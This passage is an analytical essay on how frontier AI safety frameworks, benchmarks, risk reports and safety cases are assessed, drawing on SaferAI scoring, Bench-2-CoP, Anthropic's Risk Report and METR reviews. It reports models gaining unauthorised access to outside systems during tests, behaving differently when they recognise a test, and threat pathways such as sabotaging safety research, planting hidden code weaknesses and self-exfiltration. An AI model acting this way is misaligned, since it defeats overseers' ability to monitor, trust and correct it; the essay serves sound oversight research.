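No committee has written an equivalent of DO-178C for these models. The closest is a safety framework, a policy in which a company sets out how it will manage catastrophic risks from its own models. Twelve companies published one after a 2024 summit on AI in Seoul. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a policy should work. The company first decides how much risk it will accept, then sets pairs of thresholds. If a model reaches a certain level of capability, its safeguards have to reach a certain level of effectiveness. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, its filters might have to block 99.9% of requests for such help. A company that can't meet the safeguard threshold should pause development or release until it can.

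Two sets of rules now refer to these frameworks.

| Guideline | What a developer has to show | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own framework | That it assessed the risks it chose to cover and applied the safeguards it promised | Whoever the company chooses, and the public as far as the company publishes |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | A framework that meets the code's criteria for managing systemic risks, from identifying them to reporting serious incidents | The EU AI Office |
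| California's SB 53 | A published framework that also covers models used only inside the company, and conduct that matches it | The public, and the state if it suspects a violation |

The EU code concerns models with "systemic risk", which regulators typically identify by how much computation was used to train them. The code names four systemic risks: harmful manipulation, cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. Developers can demonstrate compliance with the AI Act by signing the code, but signing does not bring the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard would.

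SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that what would count as a violation is still unclear. The law also gives companies a reason to promise less in their frameworks, since they can't violate commitments they haven't made.

An AI company can revise its own framework before an assessment, whereas a car manufacturer can't rewrite ISO 26262. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a dispute over one such revision by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The critic Nathan Calvin objected that the new version abandoned the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not provide enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. There are good reasons to revise a policy when the technology changes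 this fast, but a company may conform fully both before and after a revision while promising less afterwards. An assessor therefore needs the version history as well as the statement of conformance.

### How the frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues assessed the 12 frameworks in December 2025, in work for the organisation SaferAI. They used 65 weighted criteria, which follow an earlier proposal based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They supported each of the 780 scores with a quotation and a reason. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%.

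| Area | Median score | Score from combining the best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The last column shows what a company would score if it matched the best of the 12 on every criterion. That score is three times the median but little more than half the available marks.

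Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for risks nobody has identified yet. Their frameworks concentrate on categories of risk chosen in advance, so a company could follow its framework fully without searching for any others. None scored 25% or more on defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds use words such as "severe" without measurable conditions, and most companies reserve discretion over major decisions with phrases like "as appropriate". Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit.

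These scores measure documents against one group's criteria. Siméon Campos, who led the proposal behind the criteria, is also one of the assessors. The assessors checked whether the documents contained commitments, without judging the quality of those commitments, and they acknowledge that the scoring was partly subjective. A score of 34% therefore doesn't mean that Anthropic's models are four times as safe as Cohere's. A company with less capable models may also need fewer safeguards.

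A company's practice can differ from its written policy. Anthropic uses filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in this filtering that lasted about eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, and that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. The assessment of frameworks took place during that period, but it could not have revealed the gap because it scored written policies.

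### What public benchmarks test

Companies often publish results on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) examined how well such questions match the EU code, which lists 13 capabilities and nine propensities (behavioural tendencies) that developers should evaluate. The study used 194,955 questions from five benchmarks that appear in major developers' reports and a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled each question with the capabilities or propensities it tests, sometimes several.

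| Category in the EU code | Questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate, or present false information as fact | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Lack of performance reliability | 36,258 |
| Processing several kinds of data, such as text and images | 9,502 |
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving people | 642 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| CBRN capabilities | 17 |
| Power-seeking and resistance to changes in its goals | 15 |
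| Reasoning about itself | 11 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Copying or improving itself | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 0 |
| Colluding with other AI systems | 0 |
| Conflict or poor coordination with other AI systems | 0 |

The table omits seven categories, each with between 169 and 1,857 questions. The benchmarks cover 17 of all 22 categories, or 77%, if one question is enough to count a category as covered. Coverage falls to 55% if a category needs at least 100 questions, and to 27% if it needs at least 1,000. A developer who reported only the 77% figure would hide that it counts autonomy as covered on the basis of five questions.

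Some of the large counts also overstate how much is tested. Most of the 9,502 questions about processing several kinds of data contain only text, such as a geometry problem that describes a diagram in words. MMLU, a collection of exam questions, supplies most of the questions on hallucination because the study treats a wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination. A model that doesn't know the answer would look the same as one that invents facts.

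The total for loss of control shrinks in the same way. Prandi and colleagues connect 844 questions to this risk, but 813 of them come from the category of misalignment with human intent, which leaves 31 from other categories. Most of the 813 test knowledge of ethical theories, and a model can describe utilitarianism correctly and still deceive its users. At the other extreme, the study reports 88.2% coverage for harmful manipulation. That figure adds up the counts for five categories and may count the same question more than once, so it can't be read as a share of the questions.

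Gemini's classification of the questions may not be fully reliable. Its labels agreed well overall with those experts gave to a sample of 597 questions. But if questions on offensive cyber capabilities are as rare as the results suggest, a sample of that size would contain about 0.1 of them on average, so it could hardly test whether Gemini recognises them. Gemini also assigned 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam to the tendency to use capabilities harmfully, and exactly the same number to hallucination, which suggests that it applied the labels in bulk rather than reading each question carefully.

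The choice of benchmarks matters more. Prandi and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported results on SecureBio, a set of tests about biological risks, but the study did not include it among its six benchmarks. It also left out confidential evaluations by outside organisations, and Prandi and colleagues argue that evidence the public can't see doesn't close the gap in accountability. The study therefore shows well what widely used public questions leave out. It doesn't show that companies have never tested for these dangers, and its results predate much of the current evidence. Anthropic's August 2026 report, for example, has a section on automated research, a category in which the study found no questions.

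To find out whether a model would evade oversight, testers need to give it tools, a task and an opportunity to do so. Thousands of new exam questions would not fill the most serious gaps, so Prandi and colleagues recommend interactive tests in simulated environments.

### Anthropic's risk report and METR's review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) tries to argue from evidence of this kind to a conclusion about catastrophe. Its first part concerns misalignment, roughly a model acting on reasoning that an informed, reasonable person would find unethical or clearly objectionable. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low for models up to 15 July 2026, up from very low in February.

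Anthropic's argument has eight main claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe and widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped notice, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment. These claims point to a very low risk, but Anthropic rated it "low" because of its uncertainty.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the argument on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would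 detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence suggested.

Anthropic's policy provides for periodic risk reports, and the company produced one with a detailed argument and a list of its weaknesses, which is evidence that it followed this part of its framework. METR's criticism concerns whether the evidence covers the report's claims, which varies by claim. The models' limited capabilities support the claim that they were unlikely to cause a catastrophe in July 2026, but provide much less support for the claim that they are not misaligned.

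The difference will matter more as models improve. Stelling and colleagues distinguish three common arguments in safety cases for frontier models: the model is unable to cause the harm, safeguards would prevent it, or the model is unlikely to attempt it. METR's agreement rests mostly on the first. A more capable successor could invalidate that argument even if Anthropic trained and monitored it in the same way, and the safety case would then have to rely on the other two.

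Anthropic argues that the expected harm is low, not that it has ruled out misalignment. It acknowledges that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes and that dangerous tendencies could change suddenly with scale. METR's harshest criticism therefore concerns a stronger claim than Anthropic's overall rating. The criticism is still relevant to that rating, because Anthropic's case relies partly on severe misalignment being unlikely.

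The eight claims also depend on each other, so one mistake could undermine many of them. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the AI commentator Mowshowitz, Anthropic acknowledges that many would fail if its models did have strong covert capabilities.

Anthropic explicitly claims that its threat modelling covers the hazards sufficiently. It describes eight pathways to catastrophe, such as a model sabotaging safety research, inserting hidden weaknesses into code, or copying itself out of the company's control.

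Mowshowitz disagrees. Anthropic designed its defences with these eight pathways in mind, so its success against them may not be typical of how it would handle a pathway nobody had considered. Mowshowitz compares this to testing a model on its training examples. A fairer test would use pathways the defences' designers had never seen, much as SMIRK's developers kept some human figures out of training. An outside team could invent such pathways, although it might share many of Anthropic's assumptions.

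### A search that missed an incident

A reference set can be incomplete even when a company is actively looking for problems, as a search by Anthropic shows. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet, so the testers were wrong about the conditions of their own tests.

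Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have had internet access, and in July it reported three incidents. The automated search that collected those transcripts had missed some others. Anthropic found them in August while preparing material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, which a more careful scan of the original transcripts could not have found.

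The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is much stronger evidence than the first search provided, and finding all four known incidents again is a useful check on the method. But it is weaker evidence about incidents unlike the known ones, and because Claude was reviewing Claude's behaviour, it may have missed problems as a reviewer that it also missed when acting.

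Mowshowitz takes the episode as a reason to doubt Anthropic's argument that its monitoring would catch a misaligned model, because Anthropic noticed the first incidents only in a retrospective review. The incidents happened in an outside partner's tests, so they don't directly measure how well Anthropic monitors its internal work. But they show that preparing evidence for an outsider can reveal a gap the developer had missed.

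### A threshold that may have been crossed

METR also examined Anthropic's evidence on the risk that AI, by automating research, could speed up AI development so much that people could not manage its dangers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

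METR accepts the conclusion about risk, and the doubt here is about the framework. An early warning threshold is supposed to trigger a response before a catastrophe is near, so crossing it doesn't mean that one is. But if a company can't tell whether it has crossed the threshold, the commitment attached to it offers little protection. Anthropic had also updated this threshold since its previous report, so an assessor would have to check which wording applied.

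METR had extensive access to non-public data for this review, whereas Jurkovic and colleagues had worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Readers still can't check most of the reasoning. METR's companion document, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), explains that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster, which is a legitimate concern, particularly if faster progress is itself the risk. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know roughly what is missing.

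METR could state its highest-level conclusions freely. In the misalignment review, Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part. Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic did neither and that they changed none of their conclusions. Those rights could still matter in a review with worse findings. An aviation authority, by contrast, doesn't need an aircraft manufacturer's permission to publish its objections.

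### When neither tests nor records can be taken at face value

Models may behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested, which would make test results unrepresentative in a way that more varied tests may not fix. In a hypothetical case, a model takes a dangerous shortcut in 5% of tasks in real use but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 80% of tests. The developers would measure a rate of 1%, or 0% if the model recognised every test. Running a million more tests of the same kind would make the measured rate more precise but no closer to the real one.

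Anthropic lists this among its limitations but argues that it only partly undermines the alignment assessment. METR (2026) had raised the same concern in March, in a review of Anthropic's earlier report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Mowshowitz expects the effect to be larger in the cases that matter, because a dangerously misaligned model would have the most reason to behave well in a test. Monitored use inside the company could help because it consists of real work, but only if the monitoring doesn't change the model's behavior.

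Training data can pass a safety screen and still produce a misaligned model. A log showing that every file passed is sound process evidence that the screening took place, but it can't establish that the data were harmless. Tests and process evidence can normally make up for each other's weaknesses, but with general-purpose models both may fail together. An assessor therefore shouldn't treat a clean screening log and a clean test record as two strong, independent reasons for confidence.

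### Proposals for safety cases

Because a general-purpose model has no fixed domain, Habli and colleagues assess it together with the system that uses it. Their BIG argument (for "balanced, integrated and grounded") connects an argument about the model to one about the system's safety. It also includes an ethical argument, which covers safety alongside values such as privacy and fairness. If the system also contains a model trained for one purpose, such as a pedestrian detector, that model has its own argument based on AMLAS.

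Suppose a hospital uses a language model to summarise patients' notes. The developer's evidence that the model won't help anyone make a weapon has no bearing on whether a summary omits an allergy. But the hospital can list the kinds of notes, the patients and the ways a bad summary could hurt someone, so coverage can again be measured for that one use. The hospital can also add safeguards that no model developer could provide, such as showing doctors the original list of allergies next to every summary.

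This works less well for harms outside any planned use. A person who wants to misuse a public chatbot won't write a safety case for it, and many of Anthropic's eight pathways begin inside the company that trained the model. Habli and colleagues partly answer this by noting that even a claim about dangerous capabilities rests on assumptions about a wider system. For instance, testing whether a model could help a non-expert make a biological weapon means treating the model as a source of knowledge open to the public. By the same reasoning, a company could write a system safety case for its own research environment, which is large but under its control, and list what each model can access and who checks its work.

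A safety case can also become a bureaucratic exercise. Habli and colleagues cite the review that exposed this danger after a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft was lost over Afghanistan in 2006. The risk is at least as great for a general-purpose model, because each of its many uses could generate its own paperwork.

Lee and colleagues instead offer templates that developers can reuse. They classify the claims, arguments and evidence in AI safety cases, then combine them into patterns for common problems. In one pattern, evaluation is a process of discovery, and each newly found capability or failure changes the scope of the case. If testers learn that a model can find security flaws, that discovery is a defeater for any claim that assumed it couldn't, and the developers have to add the new hazards to the list. This can lower coverage, as adding allergic reactions did for the insulin pump. The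 pattern helps a team respond to discoveries, but the team can't use it to work out how many capabilities or failures remain undiscovered.

For tasks where nobody has a reliable set of correct answers, another pattern is to compare the new system with an existing one and argue that it adds little or no risk. This can make the problem manageable, because developers only have to examine what has changed. However, the existing system may never have been shown to be safe. Small increases in risk also accumulate. If each of ten successive versions adds 5% to the risk of the one before, the last is 63% riskier than the starting point. Stelling and colleagues raise a similar concern about companies that measure their risk relative to competitors, because they could all lower their standards together.

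The remaining patterns cover updates and threshold-based decisions. Lee and colleagues also envisage tools that link each version of a safety case to its test results, let a regulator or accredited third party check it, and store approved versions in a registry. These tools would make it easier to see when a company had changed a threshold or dropped a claim, but they would not settle how much confidential evidence the company must hand over.

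A template can prompt developers to supply an argument they might have forgotten, but filling every slot is another form of clause coverage. A case could include all seven of Lee and colleagues' families of evidence, from experiments to expert opinion, yet address only one hazard. Their case study also doesn't test the approach on the hardest problems, because the AI system it examines, which evaluates tenders for a government, has a known purpose, a known user and a limited set of decisions it could get wrong.
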